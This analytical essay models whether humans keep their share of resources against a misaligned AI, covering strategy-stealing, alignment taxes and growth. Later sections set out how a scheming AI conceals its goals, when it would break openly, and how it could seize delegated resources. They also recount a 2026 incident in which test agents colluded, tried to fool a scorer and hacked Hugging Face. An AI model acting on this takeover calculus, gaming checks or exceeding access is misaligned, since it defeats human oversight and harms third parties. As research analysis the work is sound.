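# Temporary handicaps of misaligned AI and the lasting cost of alignment

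## The strategy-stealing argument and the costs on each side

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. In current systems, the word mostly describes shoddy conduct. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes models that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly have not. Arguments about the long-run future concern a system that has its own goals for the world and would compete with people for the means to reach them. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) gives the usual reason to expect such competition, which goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others: power and resources help with almost any final goal, so almost any AI with such a goal has a reason to gather them. Such an AI may also have a reason to behave well until it is strong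 enough to stop. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who calls this behaviour scheming, put its probability at 25% in *Scheming AIs* (2023), assuming that developers use baseline training methods to build goal-directed AIs sophisticated enough to scheme.

The aligned side, which opposes the misaligned AI, consists of people and the AI systems that act on their behalf. "Aligned" describes whom an AI serves, not whether that person's aims are good. *Misalignment or misuse?* argues at length that a person in command of an aligned AI strong enough to dominate humanity would be dangerous too.

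Suppose the aligned side and a misaligned AI each hold some share of the world's money, computers, land and political influence. Does the aligned side keep its share over the long run, or does the misaligned AI gradually take it?

### Taylor's coalition argument

AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) begins with a case in which misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. Humans could divide into 99 groups, each with about as many resources as the AI. If each group gains influence as effectively as the AI, then by symmetry each should expect to end up with as much influence as the AI, giving humans 99% in total. Christiano credits the argument to Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, which contains a proof.

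Taylor's model is a game with n players. Each player picks an action, and the players then divide a prize of size 1, with nobody receiving less than zero. The division may also depend on X, a fact about the world that nobody knows. The game is symmetric, so a player's portion depends on everyone's actions but not on who the player is. Taylor proves that, for any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure an expected portion of at least (k − 1)/k, whatever X turns out to be, if it knows the other players' policies. Christiano's case is k = 100, where the coalition has at least 99% of the players.

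Suppose there are a hundred players, one of whom is the rival, and the rival picks its action at random from some probability distribution. Each of the other 99 players draws an action independently from the same distribution. By symmetry, all hundred players expect a hundredth of the prize. If the rival is itself a coalition, the majority splits into blocks of the rival's size, and each block copies the rival's joint policy. The majority never has to guess X, because X affects the copies and the original in the same way. The blocks also don't have to coordinate with one another. Taylor thought this mattered because a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, which makes it hard for a large coalition to keep a shared plan secret.

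Minorities have no such guarantee. Taylor's other theorem describes a game in which the players who name the most popular number split the prize. A majority coalition can agree on a random number, vote for it together and take nearly everything. So the argument protects people only while they and their AI systems hold most of the resources, and if misaligned AIs ever held the majority, it would protect the AIs. A majority's guaranteed share of the prize can also fall further below its share of the players than the 99-to-1 case suggests. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed to games in which a coalition just short of two thirds of the players cannot get more than half of the prize.

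This game differs a good deal from the real world. Its prize has a fixed size, whereas in reality one side can threaten to destroy things that both sides value, as the researcher Lukas Finnveden noted in a comment on Christiano's post. The 99% is an average over possible outcomes, so it could mean a certain 99% of the future or a gamble with a 1-in-100 chance of losing everything. Taylor herself named two difficulties with copying. The majority has to know something about the rival's policy, and the best way to gain resources depends on one's circumstances. The majority would therefore have to copy a way of turning circumstances into resources, and Taylor left open how to do that.

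### The strategy-stealing assumption

Applying the argument from the game to the real world depends on Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, for any strategy that a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning resources and power whose use can be decided later. Flexibility matters because people, unlike an AI that only wants paperclips, do not yet know what they want in the long run. They need to be able to keep pace with the AI before making that choice.

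The name comes from game theory, where a strategy-stealing argument shows that the second player in certain games cannot have a guaranteed win, because the first player could use the same strategy. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, asked what would happen if the misaligned AI followed a plan that the aligned AI could not observe or understand. Christiano replied that he imagined the aligned AI using whatever procedure the rival had used to find the plan, rather than watching the rival. This partly answers Taylor's first difficulty, but the aligned side then needs AI systems that search for strategies as well as the rival's do while remaining aligned.

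Christiano defends the assumption by arguing that groups with different preferences will eventually reach efficient outcomes, meaning outcomes that no change would improve for everyone, though he grants that bargaining can fail. If groups do reach such outcomes, the long-run future depends on which outcomes are possible and how much weight each set of preferences carries in the choice among them. People today can do little to change which outcomes are possible, because that depends mostly on distant stars. Faster expansion into space would bring more stars within reach, but present decisions move the schedule by decades, while astronomical events take millions of millennia. So unless people today cause extinction, their actions matter mainly by changing the weights.

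Much of an agent's influence comes from the resources it controls, and strategies for gaining resources look easiest to copy. An aligned AI can run the same business as a misaligned one and pay the profits into a different bank account. Other strategies depend on allies, such as preferring to work with agents who share one's values. A majority can copy this strategy from a minority, but a minority cannot copy it from a majority. Christiano is least confident that copying works when influence comes through rules. In a parliament with obscure procedures, one faction might find a manoeuvre that works only for its own cause. The others would need to keep open the option of setting up a different parliament, and he is unsure whether copying is possible even then.

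He offers no clean proof and lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He concludes that it is not strictly true but is a good enough approximation for people to act as if it were. A poll attached to the post asked for the probability that this conclusion is right. Of the 23 people whose answers it shows, 18 answered below 50%. The median was 28%, and the answers ran from 5% to 75%. These were self-selected forum readers, several of them alignment researchers, so the poll is weak evidence about the truth, but it does show that people who understood the argument well did not find it compelling.

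Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed that people would probably keep at least 99% of the resources if they had solved alignment, held 99% to begin with and did not fight among themselves. But he was puzzled about how the world would reach that starting point. In the scenarios that worried him most, people fail to solve alignment but deploy misaligned AIs anyway, and those AIs acquire most of the resources. A 99-to-1 start seemed to him more likely in a world that had mostly solved alignment, where a few misaligned systems appeared by accident or through malice. He was not disputing the strategy-stealing assumption, only the starting shares, which it does not guarantee.

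Wei Dai suggested that strategy-stealing makes more sense as a goal than as an assumption, with researchers finding out what would make it true and then working on that. Christiano had meant it as a premise for other arguments, but he agreed that the research goal deserved a better name. Pursuing that goal means looking at why equal resources can lead to unequal influence. The difficulty of aligning AI is the first reason on Christiano's own list.

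### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is what developers give up by building an aligned AI instead of an unaligned one, which may include money, time, computing power or performance. At one extreme the tax is zero, and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. At the other, alignment removes everything useful about the system. Christiano describes a world close to this second extreme, in which every sufficiently smart AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips. "Build a really smart AI" is then an excellent strategy for someone who wants paperclips and useless to everyone else. Most discussion concerns cases in between, where developers can either accept the tax or do research to lower it.

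Even a moderate alignment tax weakens the coalition argument. By symmetry, each of the 99 human groups had the same expected influence as the AI because all were equally good at turning resources into influence. If every group must use part of its computing power to check its own AI systems, or must use weaker systems that it can trust, then each group does worse than the misaligned AI, which uses no resources to make itself serve human wishes. People start with 99 groups to the AI's one, so they could absorb a considerable loss, but for how long depends on whether they lose resources once or grow more slowly every year.

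In *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* (2020), alignment researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a precise way to define the asymmetry. To measure how strongly a model pursues a given goal, he ranks all possible actions by how well they serve the goal, then finds the smallest top fraction q from which a random choice does as well as the model. The model's optimisation power is −log₂ q, so a model that only matches a random choice from the best quarter of actions has 2 bits, and one that matches a random choice from the best 1 in 1,024 has 10. A training method is compatible with strategy-stealing if it produces models with about the same number of bits whichever goal the developers choose from the set they might care about, meaning that the standard deviation across those goals is small.

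Hubinger compares goals by rank, so a method scores worse if it yields 10 bits for one goal and 6 for another, but not because a goal is hard to satisfy in absolute terms. His definition also covers a failure that Taylor's game leaves out. An AI might obey a company's chief executive faithfully and still be much better at making the company money than at improving the world. The executive would then give it more and more resources because it earns so much, and his other aims would lose out even without a misaligned rival. Hubinger does not measure the gap, so its size in any real training method is a separate question.

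### Costs that fall on the misaligned AI

The coalition argument requires equal resources to give equal influence, but it doesn't require either side to be free of burdens. Suppose each side owns 100 identical machines. The aligned side uses 20 of them to supervise the other 80, and the misaligned AI loses the equivalent of 20 by having to keep its intentions secret. The two sides are equally matched, as they would be if neither had a burden. A handicap on the misaligned AI can therefore offset an alignment tax, whether people impose the handicap or it comes from the AI's own situation.

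*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) formally models a population of AIs in which aligned variants leave some share of what they have to humans, while misaligned variants keep everything for their own goals. The aligned population resists invasion by misaligned variants if and only if the expected sanction for misalignment is at least as large as the share that aligned AIs give up.

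The balance becomes fragile when AIs themselves do the monitoring, because monitoring then weakens as the misaligned share grows. Suppose the expected sanction would be worth 0.4 if every AI were aligned, and aligned AIs leave people 0.2. In the model, the sanction shrinks in proportion to the aligned share, so it falls to 0.2 when half of the AIs are misaligned. Misaligned variants die out if their share is below half and take over if it is above. The model contains no data, and people may find it hard to set sanctions accurately for AIs more capable than they are. Still, it is useful for showing that the difference between the two sides' costs is what matters.

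That difference can change with time, because some of the misaligned AI's burdens are temporary handicaps, which last only until some condition changes. An AI that hides because people could shut it down has no need to hide once they cannot. In the example of the 100 machines, it would get its 20 machines back while the aligned side went on supervising, and the two sides would no longer be level. Whether that matters depends on how long the handicaps last, whether the alignment tax falls in the meantime, and how much of the contest is over when they end. People might use the early period to build a lasting lead, or they might hold their share for some years and then lose it.

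Six costs bear on the answer. Three fall on the misaligned AI:

- An AI that has to pass as aligned must avoid any plan that would expose it, and must spend much of its effort on work that people actually want.
- Until machines can keep power stations, mines and chip factories running by themselves, a misaligned AI depends on human workers.
- A misaligned AI that wants to build a more capable successor has to make that successor share its goals, which may be as hard for it as alignment is for people.

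The other three fall on the aligned side:

- The alignment tax may grow as AI becomes more capable, and may later shrink or disappear once the technology matures.
- AI developers already pay something for safety measures, and what they pay gives a first indication of the scale.
- Some costs come from human values themselves, such as the need to keep people alive while they work out what they want, and better alignment research might never remove them.

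## How temporary and lasting costs change each side's share

A five-year handicap is easier to compare with a tax that lasts for centuries if both are measured by their effect on the odds, meaning the aligned side's resources divided by the misaligned side's. In Christiano's example, the odds start at 99 to 1. A simple growth model shows when, if ever, they reach parity, or 1 to 1. The model's growth rates and costs are round numbers that nobody has measured, so it is an illustration, not a forecast.

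### A constant tax and a temporary handicap

If neither side bears any costs, and both reinvest what they produce and grow at the same rate g, the odds stay at 99 to 1 whether g is 2% or 70% a year. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) applies the same arithmetic to countries. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio stays at eight.

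If the alignment tax permanently lowers the aligned side's annual growth rate from g to g − τ, with τ = 0.05, the aligned side grows five percentage points a year more slowly than its rival. The natural logarithm of the odds starts at ln 99, or about 4.6, and falls by 0.05 a year. It reaches zero, where the two sides have equal shares, after about 92 years.

A temporary handicap pushes the other way. It lowers the misaligned AI's growth rate by h for the first T years and then disappears. At any time t after that,

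ln(odds) = ln(starting odds) + hT − τt

and parity comes at

t = (ln(starting odds) + hT) / τ

Suppose h = 0.3 and T = 5. The aligned side gains at first, because the handicap slows the misaligned AI more than the tax slows the aligned side. After five years, the odds in the aligned side's favor have risen to about 345 to 1. The handicap then ends but the tax continues, and the two sides reach parity after about 122 years, compared with 92 without the handicap.

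The handicap therefore delays parity by hT/τ, which is 30 years here. Only the product hT matters, so a handicap of 0.15 for ten years would have the same effect as one of 0.3 for five. After the handicap ends, the odds stay about 4.5 times as high as they would otherwise have been. But this gain is fixed, while the loss from the tax keeps accumulating, so a constant tax eventually outweighs the gain, however small the tax is. Doubling the length of the handicap would delay parity by another 30 years, while halving the tax would delay it by another 122.

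### A tax that fades

The tax need not stay constant. If it starts at 0.05 and shrinks as 0.05·e^(−t/20), it halves about every 14 years and adds up to 0.05 × 20 = 1 over all future time, so it can never lower the logarithm of the odds by more than 1. With the same handicap as before, the odds settle at 99 × e^(1.5 − 1), or about 163 to 1. The two sides never reach parity, and the aligned share settles near 99.4%, slightly above where it began. Without the handicap, it would settle at about 97.3%.

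The aligned side's share runs as follows:

| Year | Constant tax, no handicap | Constant tax, five-year handicap | Fading tax, five-year handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 5 | 98.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 50 | 89.0% | 97.3% | 99.4% |
| 100 | 40.0% | 74.9% | 99.4% |
| 150 | 5.2% | 19.7% | 99.4% |

The constant tax does little visible harm for a long time. With the handicap in place, people still hold more than 97% after half a century, and most of the fall in their share happens in the decades around parity. Someone who watched only the shares before then might wrongly conclude that the contest was safe.

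If the tax fades, people avoid parity for good as long as its total over all time stays below ln(starting odds) + hT, which is about 6.1 in the example. A tax that starts at 0.05 would bring parity only if it took more than about 85 years to halve. A short, severe tax can add up quickly. A tax of 0.5 for ten years removes 5 from the logarithm of the odds and leaves people with about three quarters of all resources. A tax that levels off above zero eventually brings parity, after roughly 1,040 years if it levels off at 0.005.

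### Level costs and growth costs

In these examples the tax slows the aligned side's growth, but many costs do not affect growth. *The fiscal mix and output*, by the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's fiscal watchdog, distinguishes level effects from growth effects. A level effect moves output to a new level and changes growth only during the transition, while a growth effect changes the long-run growth rate. Similarly, a level cost reduces a side's resources once without changing its growth rate, whereas a growth cost creates a gap that compounds.

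If an accident destroys a tenth of the aligned side's machines, its odds fall from 99 to 1 to 89.1 to 1, and its share falls from 99% to 98.9% and stays there. If the aligned side instead loses a tenth of its reinvestment every year, it grows at nine tenths of the misaligned side's rate, so its resources grow only 1.87-fold each time the misaligned AI's double. After one and a half of these doublings, the odds have fallen as far as they did in the accident. After ten they have halved, and after about 66 the two sides are level.

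Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years, according to Forethought. At that pace, the 66 doublings needed for parity would take about 2,000 years. An automated economy might grow much faster. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts on how fast such an economy could reproduce itself, gives a central estimate of four to eight months per doubling, which would bring parity in 22 to 44 years.

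The time to parity is inversely proportional to the growth cost, so a 20% cut brings parity after 33 doublings and a 50% cut after 13. In the extreme case, only one side grows. Forethought gives the example of a company that acquires $1 trillion of physical capital while the rest of the world holds about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month for nine months, it would reach $512 trillion. Forethought calls its assumptions generous and would have bet against such fast growth immediately after human-level AI arrived. But a side that doesn't grow loses even a 400-to-1 lead after the other side doubles nine times.

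Large level costs can be serious too. An AI that cares more about the distant future than people do would put more of its resources into influencing it. In the strategy-stealing post, Christiano treated this as a possible one-time advantage that leaves the basic dynamics unchanged. Wei Dai replied in the comments that he was not sure the advantage would come only once, and he thought that even a one-time advantage could lose people much of what the universe might offer. If people put a tenth of their resources towards long-run influence and the AI puts in everything, the effective odds drop from 99 to 1 to 9.9 to 1, and the human share is 91%. If people put in a hundredth, the sides start roughly equal. The loss doesn't compound, but people don't automatically recover it later either.

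### When a cost slows growth

Whether an alignment tax is a level cost or a growth cost depends on where growth comes from. Economists have long disagreed about the same question for ordinary taxes, and *Two Perspectives on Growth and Taxes* (1994) compares two models that give different answers. In Robert Solow's model, a change in taxes affects the level of output but not its growth rate. In a model that draws on Frank Knight's ideas, tax policy helps determine the long-run growth rate.

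Solow's answer follows from diminishing returns. With a fixed number of workers, each additional machine adds less output than the one before. A country that invests less ends up with fewer machines per worker, but it then grows as fast as any other, at the pace that technology and population allow. In the textbook version, where a third of national income goes to the owners of machines, a permanent 10% cut in investment leaves output about 5% lower. In the contest, this permanently lowers the odds from 99 to 1 to about 94 to 1.

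Without diminishing returns, capital grows at a rate of s·a − δ, where a is the yearly output of a unit of capital, s is the share of output reinvested, and δ is the fraction of capital that wears out each year. Suppose a = 1 and δ = 0.2. If an owner reinvests all output, capital grows at 0.8 a year. If a tax takes a tenth of output and the owner reinvests the rest, it grows at 0.7. The tax cuts growth by an eighth rather than a tenth because the owner must still replace the same fraction of capital each year.

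Evidence from the late twentieth century leans towards Solow's model. Karras (1999), in *Taxes and Growth*, examined 11 rich economies between 1960 and 1992. Their tax rates had lasting changes, but their growth rates did not, which is evidence against a theory in which a lasting tax change brings a lasting change in growth. The OBR cites several other studies that found no link between taxes and long-run growth, and work that found some benefit from spending on education and infrastructure.

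Ideas help explain why growth rates are so similar. The economist Charles Jones argues that because ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others, a new idea can raise everyone's income. Growth in income per person then depends on growth in the number of researchers, which ultimately follows population growth. If people and a misaligned AI draw on the same stock of ideas, a heavy alignment tax makes the side that bears it poorer, but that side still benefits from new technology as much as its rival does. The tax is then a level cost, so a ratio of 99 to 1 falls a little and stays at the lower level.

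All this assumes that nobody can manufacture workers. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) considers what happens when that changes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. Today people consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, since extra factories are little use without workers to staff them. Once robots can do the work, an economy can build its own workforce and keep growing without new ideas by building more of everything.

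*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates the fastest rate at which the whole system could copy itself, using US government tables that record what each industry buys from every other, along with how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly it wears out. After allowing for the cost of robots and computers, more expensive minerals and energy, and construction delays, the estimate is 0.59 to 0.95 a year, which means doubling in roughly 9 to 14 months. Consumption lowers the rate to between 0.32 and 0.57 under illustrative assumptions about how much people save. These figures assume full automation and hold other technology constant, and the series notes that most economists expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth.

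In such an economy, consumption slows growth. The series describes two countries of equal size, each able to grow at 0.8 a year. One reinvests all its output and the other reinvests half. After two years the first produces about twice as much as the second, and the gap keeps widening. Binder reaches a similar result for a single economy, which would double every 20 months if it reinvested half its output and roughly every year if it reinvested all of it. An alignment tax that took a steady share of output would slow growth in the same way.

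While human workers remain the bottleneck, an alignment tax mostly lowers the level of output rather than its growth rate. The tax begins to compound when machines can replace workers, which is also about when a misaligned AI loses the handicap of needing them. Estimates of when that will happen differ widely. A small misaligned AI could outgrow the surrounding economy earlier by buying machines and hiring people from a much larger pool.

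Some costs remain level costs even after full automation. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models an automated sector that reinvests everything it earns and also receives a stream of investment from the older economy. A larger stream raises the sector's output but not its long-run growth rate. If caution led people to put half as much money into aligned factories at the start, those factories would end up about half as large as they would otherwise have been, and an aligned advantage of 99 to 1 would become roughly 50 to 1. Starting late has the same kind of effect. Binder points out that if output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. The ratio then stays at four if both sides grow equally fast.

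The effect of the tax also depends on what it makes more expensive. Suppose that aligned AI needs twice the spending on robots and computers to do the same work, perhaps because a second system checks everything the first one does. Robots and computers are a small part of the output of an automated economy, which consists mostly of buildings, machinery, metals and energy. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives growth of 0.85 a year if labour is free, 0.79 at the central estimate of robot and computer costs, and 0.46 if those costs are ten times as high. These figures assume that factories run around the clock, and they leave out mining costs and construction delays. Interpolating between them suggests that doubling robot and computer costs would lower growth by something like 5 to 8%. Losing a tenth of all output would slow the aligned side's growth more.

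Jones and Tonetti give a reason to doubt that reinvestment would drive growth so freely. In their model of automation, every task is essential, and total output stays finite even if some tasks are done in infinite quantity. The tasks machines cannot yet do therefore limit total output. Binder argues that this matters less than one might think. If humans had to handle one task in twenty, production could still grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because people freed from other tasks could move to the remaining ones. He expects that by then AI could probably do those tasks too. If it couldn't, and growth stopped at that point, a 10% growth cost would by then have reduced the aligned share only from 99% to 98.7%.

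### What a limit on growth does

Exponential growth cannot continue forever, and a limit changes the outcome considerably. Suppose that lock-in, the point after which shares no longer change, comes when the misaligned side has grown N-fold. If the aligned side's growth rate is lower by a proportion c, its final odds are 99 × N^(−c). This result doesn't depend on how long the economy takes to double.

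Suppose N is 10^13, or ten trillion. That is roughly the Sun's total power output divided by the power people use today, so it represents an economy that has captured most of the Sun's energy. Getting there takes about 43 doublings. With a 10% growth cost, parity takes 66 doublings, so people would still hold 83% at lock-in. With a 20% cost they would hold only 20%. The two sides would hold equal shares at lock-in if the cost were about 15%.

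A lower limit is kinder to the slower side. Forethought notes that less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, and that capturing all of it could raise output about a billionfold if raw materials allowed. With N at 10^9 instead of 10^13, the aligned side finishes with these shares:

| Cut in the aligned side's growth | Doublings to parity if growth never stops | Share if growth stops at 10^9 | Share if growth stops at 10^13 |
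|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 663 | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| 5% | 133 | 97.2% | 95.7% |
| 10% | 66 | 92.6% | 83.2% |
| 20% | 33 | 61.1% | 19.9% |
| 50% | 13 | 0.3% | under 0.01% |

The results would change if the ten-trillionfold limit applied to the two economies combined rather than to the misaligned side alone. The misaligned AI would have longer to gain ground, and the aligned side would finish with a share of about 78% after a 10% cut and 9% after a 20% cut.

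A limit on growth also makes the temporary handicap more valuable, because the handicap then raises the share that people keep permanently instead of only postponing parity. If the misaligned AI bears the same handicap as in the first example, 0.3 for five years, and then grows ten-trillionfold, the aligned share at lock-in rises from 83% to 95% with a 10% growth cost, and from 20% to 45% with a 20% cost.

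Reaching a limit doesn't always lock in each side's share. Forethought distinguishes between running out of technological improvements and running out of unclaimed resources. If a country leads only in technology, others will catch up once there is nothing left to invent. If it has used its lead to claim most of the solar system's resources, the lead becomes permanent. Forethought is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could seize much more than 60% of those resources. In a contest with misaligned AI, the shares when someone becomes able to claim space therefore matter more than the shares when technology stops improving.

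### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the two economies grow separately, but in reality they would trade. Forethought's analysis of countries shows how much this could matter if growth were superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. In the simplest version, each economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so the larger economy pulls further ahead. An aligned side that started with 99% would outgrow the misaligned AI so quickly that a 10% tax would hardly matter. But once economies trade, they tend to grow together as one bloc, and the larger members lose that advantage.

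To keep their lead, people would have to stop trading with the misaligned AI, or trade only on terms that preserved that lead. Forethought thinks that a bloc with more than half of world output could outgrow everyone else, but only if it accepted a short-term loss, stayed united and kept its technology from spreading. An AI that passes as aligned would make this even harder, since people would not know whom to exclude.

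Theft and copying help whichever side is behind. The leader must discover new technology, while others can take apart its products, train their own AI on the outputs of its systems, or hack and spy. Forethought considers this the strongest objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest. In the contest with a misaligned AI, the aligned side would begin with most of the world's researchers, so it would make most of the discoveries, and the AI would steal or copy some of them. People could also copy a misaligned AI if it found better ways to build factories and they could see its methods. In either case, copying would narrow the gap in growth rates.

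Conflict can destroy resources as well as move them from one side to the other. In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith separates cases where one side has an inherent disadvantage from cases where competition leaves everyone worse off. Arms races are a familiar example of the second kind. Another is a race to settle the universe in which every side uses up resources to move faster, though all would prefer to go slowly. The odds might stay at 99 to 1 throughout such a race while both sides lost most of what they were competing for.

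The model also leaves out surprises. A new weapon, or one side's secret discovery of a cheaper way to build machines, could change the odds more overnight than a 5% tax would over decades.

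## The cost of hiding misaligned goals, and when it ends

Secrecy is the clearest real-world candidate for the temporary handicap in the growth model. A misaligned AI that people can still switch off has to look aligned, which mostly means being useful to them.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an unfriendly AI cooperates while it is weak and stops without warning once it is strong enough to win. Its cooperation becomes more convincing as it becomes more intelligent. Good behaviour in tests is then poor evidence of good goals, because a friendly AI and a clever unfriendly one would both pass. If the concealment is perfect, someone who starts with a 25% probability that an AI is scheming should still say 25% after a thousand clean tests. If a schemer instead slipped up in one test in a thousand on average, it would have only a 37%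 chance of a clean record, and that record would lower the probability to about 11%.

Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, described one way that training could teach an AI to hide its misbehaviour. Developers catch it doing something bad, such as disabling a server to cover up an error, and train it not to. The AI might learn not to misbehave, or only not to misbehave where people can catch it. Christiano didn't know which it would learn. He called the talk's conclusions speculative and put their likelihood in the tens of percent.

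### What secrecy costs

An AI that hides misaligned goals mostly loses time. It has to do the work people assign, because they would retrain it or stop using it if it didn't. The proceeds go to its owners, so if they are on the aligned side, its work makes its competitors richer.

An AI hiding misaligned goals also has to pass up profitable moves. In Christiano's example, an openly misaligned business could pay its profits into its own bank account. A hidden AI can't safely open an account, because an auditor who found it would want to know whose it was. Buying its own computers or lobbying for its own cause would also lead an auditor to ask who was behind it.

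Other misaligned AIs might make useful allies, but an AI hiding its goals would have trouble finding them, because any AI it approached could be aligned and report it to people. It may therefore have to work alone even when potential partners are nearby.

The other handicaps of hiding misaligned goals slow the AI down, but being discovered can make it lose everything at once, because people can delete it or train its goals out of it. Even if it makes no mistakes and nobody suspects it, it can lose its position when a routine upgrade replaces it with a model that has different goals.

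### How large the handicap could be

Suppose a hidden AI can devote only a fraction f of its activity to gaining influence of its own. Its own resources then grow at roughly f·g instead of g, so the handicap h from the growth model is

h = (1 − f)g

If f is 2%, then h is 98% of g. An AI that does almost nothing except its assigned work barely grows while everyone else does.

Secrecy is a small handicap during a few years of ordinary growth, but a larger one when everyone else is growing faster. In an economy that grows at 3% a year, five years of secrecy with f at 2% would raise the aligned side's odds from 99 to 1 to about 115 to 1, leaving the alignment tax aside. At 30% a year, the same five years would raise them to about 430 to 1. The earlier example, with h at 0.3, therefore assumes growth of at least 30% a year, far faster than any large economy has sustained.

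### How the hidden period can help a misaligned AI

That calculation counts only the resources the AI can use for its own ends. A successful AI also manages resources for other people. Because it seems to do good work, they buy the chips it runs on, make thousands of copies of it, and give those copies access to code, money and machinery. While it hides its goals, the AI can't use these things as it likes, but it might keep some of them when it stops hiding.

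Christiano imagined a world in which AI systems run warehouses, factories and data centres, write most code and do most trading. They would also do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, and even ordinary law enforcement. He thought AI systems acting together could probably take over such a world. He expected this to be true even if things went well, in which case they wouldn't want to take over.

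The misaligned AI could cancel the handicap by seizing a small share of resources. In the earlier example, which included the alignment tax, five years of handicap brought the odds to 345 to 1 and left the misaligned AI with about 0.29% of all resources. If it then kept another 0.71% that people had given it to run, it would be back to its original 1%. If it kept 10%, the odds would fall below 9 to 1.

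If an AI runs a warehouse, the owner could still call the police or cut the power, so the seizure works only if people can't take the resources back. The hidden period therefore helps the misaligned AI if people hand over a great deal and lose the means of recovering it, and hurts the AI if they keep those means. Nobody has measured how much people would hand over in a future economy, or how much of it they could recover.

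### What would end the need to hide

A hidden AI has reason to act openly when it expects to do better that way than by continuing to hide. Let p be its chance of success, W the value of success to the AI, F the value of what it would have left after failure, and H the value of staying hidden. It acts when

p·W + (1 − p)·F > H

Suppose W is 100, F is 0 and H is 20. The AI then needs a better than 20% chance of success.

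An AI's access to computing power outside its developer's reach raises F, because copies could keep running after the developer shut down the rest. If F rises to 10, a chance of about 11% is enough. The value of p would rise if people became unable to shut the AI down, perhaps because it ran systems they depended on or because a war had disrupted their control. A misaligned AI that still needed human workers would gain less from an open break, however good its chances of surviving one.

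A misaligned AI could also stop hiding its goals without trying to take over, if discovery no longer carried a penalty. People might learn that its goals differed from theirs and keep using it, because it was too useful to give up or because they expected a rival to use it if they didn't.

By the same inequality, an AI might act early if it expects its developer to replace it soon, because staying hidden is then worth less. With H at 5 and F at 0, it would act on a 5% chance of success. Frequent replacement may therefore produce more failed attempts, which would be dangerous but would also give people evidence they wouldn't get from a patient AI.

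### A misaligned minority in a watchful world

None of these conditions is inevitable. Christiano compared misaligned AIs to people considering a revolt or a coup. While takeover is impossible, each AI behaves well because people or other AI systems would stop it if it acted alone. If enough of them expect the others to revolt, each has a reason to join. An outside shock could trigger the change from good behavior to revolt, and so could a cascade in which a few early defections persuade more systems that people are losing control.

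A small minority of misaligned AIs may never reach the second state. Suppose a takeover needs 30% of all AI systems and only 5% are misaligned. The 5% would fail even with perfect coordination, so they would have to keep hiding, and the handicap would last, for as long as the other systems and people kept watching. With h at 0.3 and an alignment tax of 0.05, the aligned side's odds would double about every three years.

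This depends on the minority staying small. Systems from the same training process may share a flaw, so one upgrade could raise the misaligned share from 5% to a majority. People might also cut back on monitoring after years of finding nothing, though they would also find nothing if the misaligned systems were hiding well. The AI systems that do the monitoring also have to report what they find, and the agents in a serious incident in July 2026 did not.

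### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack software, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards to reveal their full ability. One was an internal research model trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, which are running copies of a model that work through tasks on their own. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve hidden data.

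OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without open access to the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents found a way to contact one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the agents ran code inside Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four of its private code repositories.

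Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answer to any task, but they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got it, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer, which led to the attack. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting their answers.

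Early reports described a simpler motive. In late July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the agents were looking for answers to the test, and quoted Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR later used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 mainly wanted information about the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted task solutions or other agents' records, though these motives were hard to separate.

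OpenAI took a long time to connect the signs, as its own dates show:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training begin leaving one another messages, and an internal team notices some of this activity late in the month |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Agent activity overloads an internal service, OpenAI finds signs of a break-in and makes repairs, and testing resumes |
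| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate and connect its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its agents' involvement |

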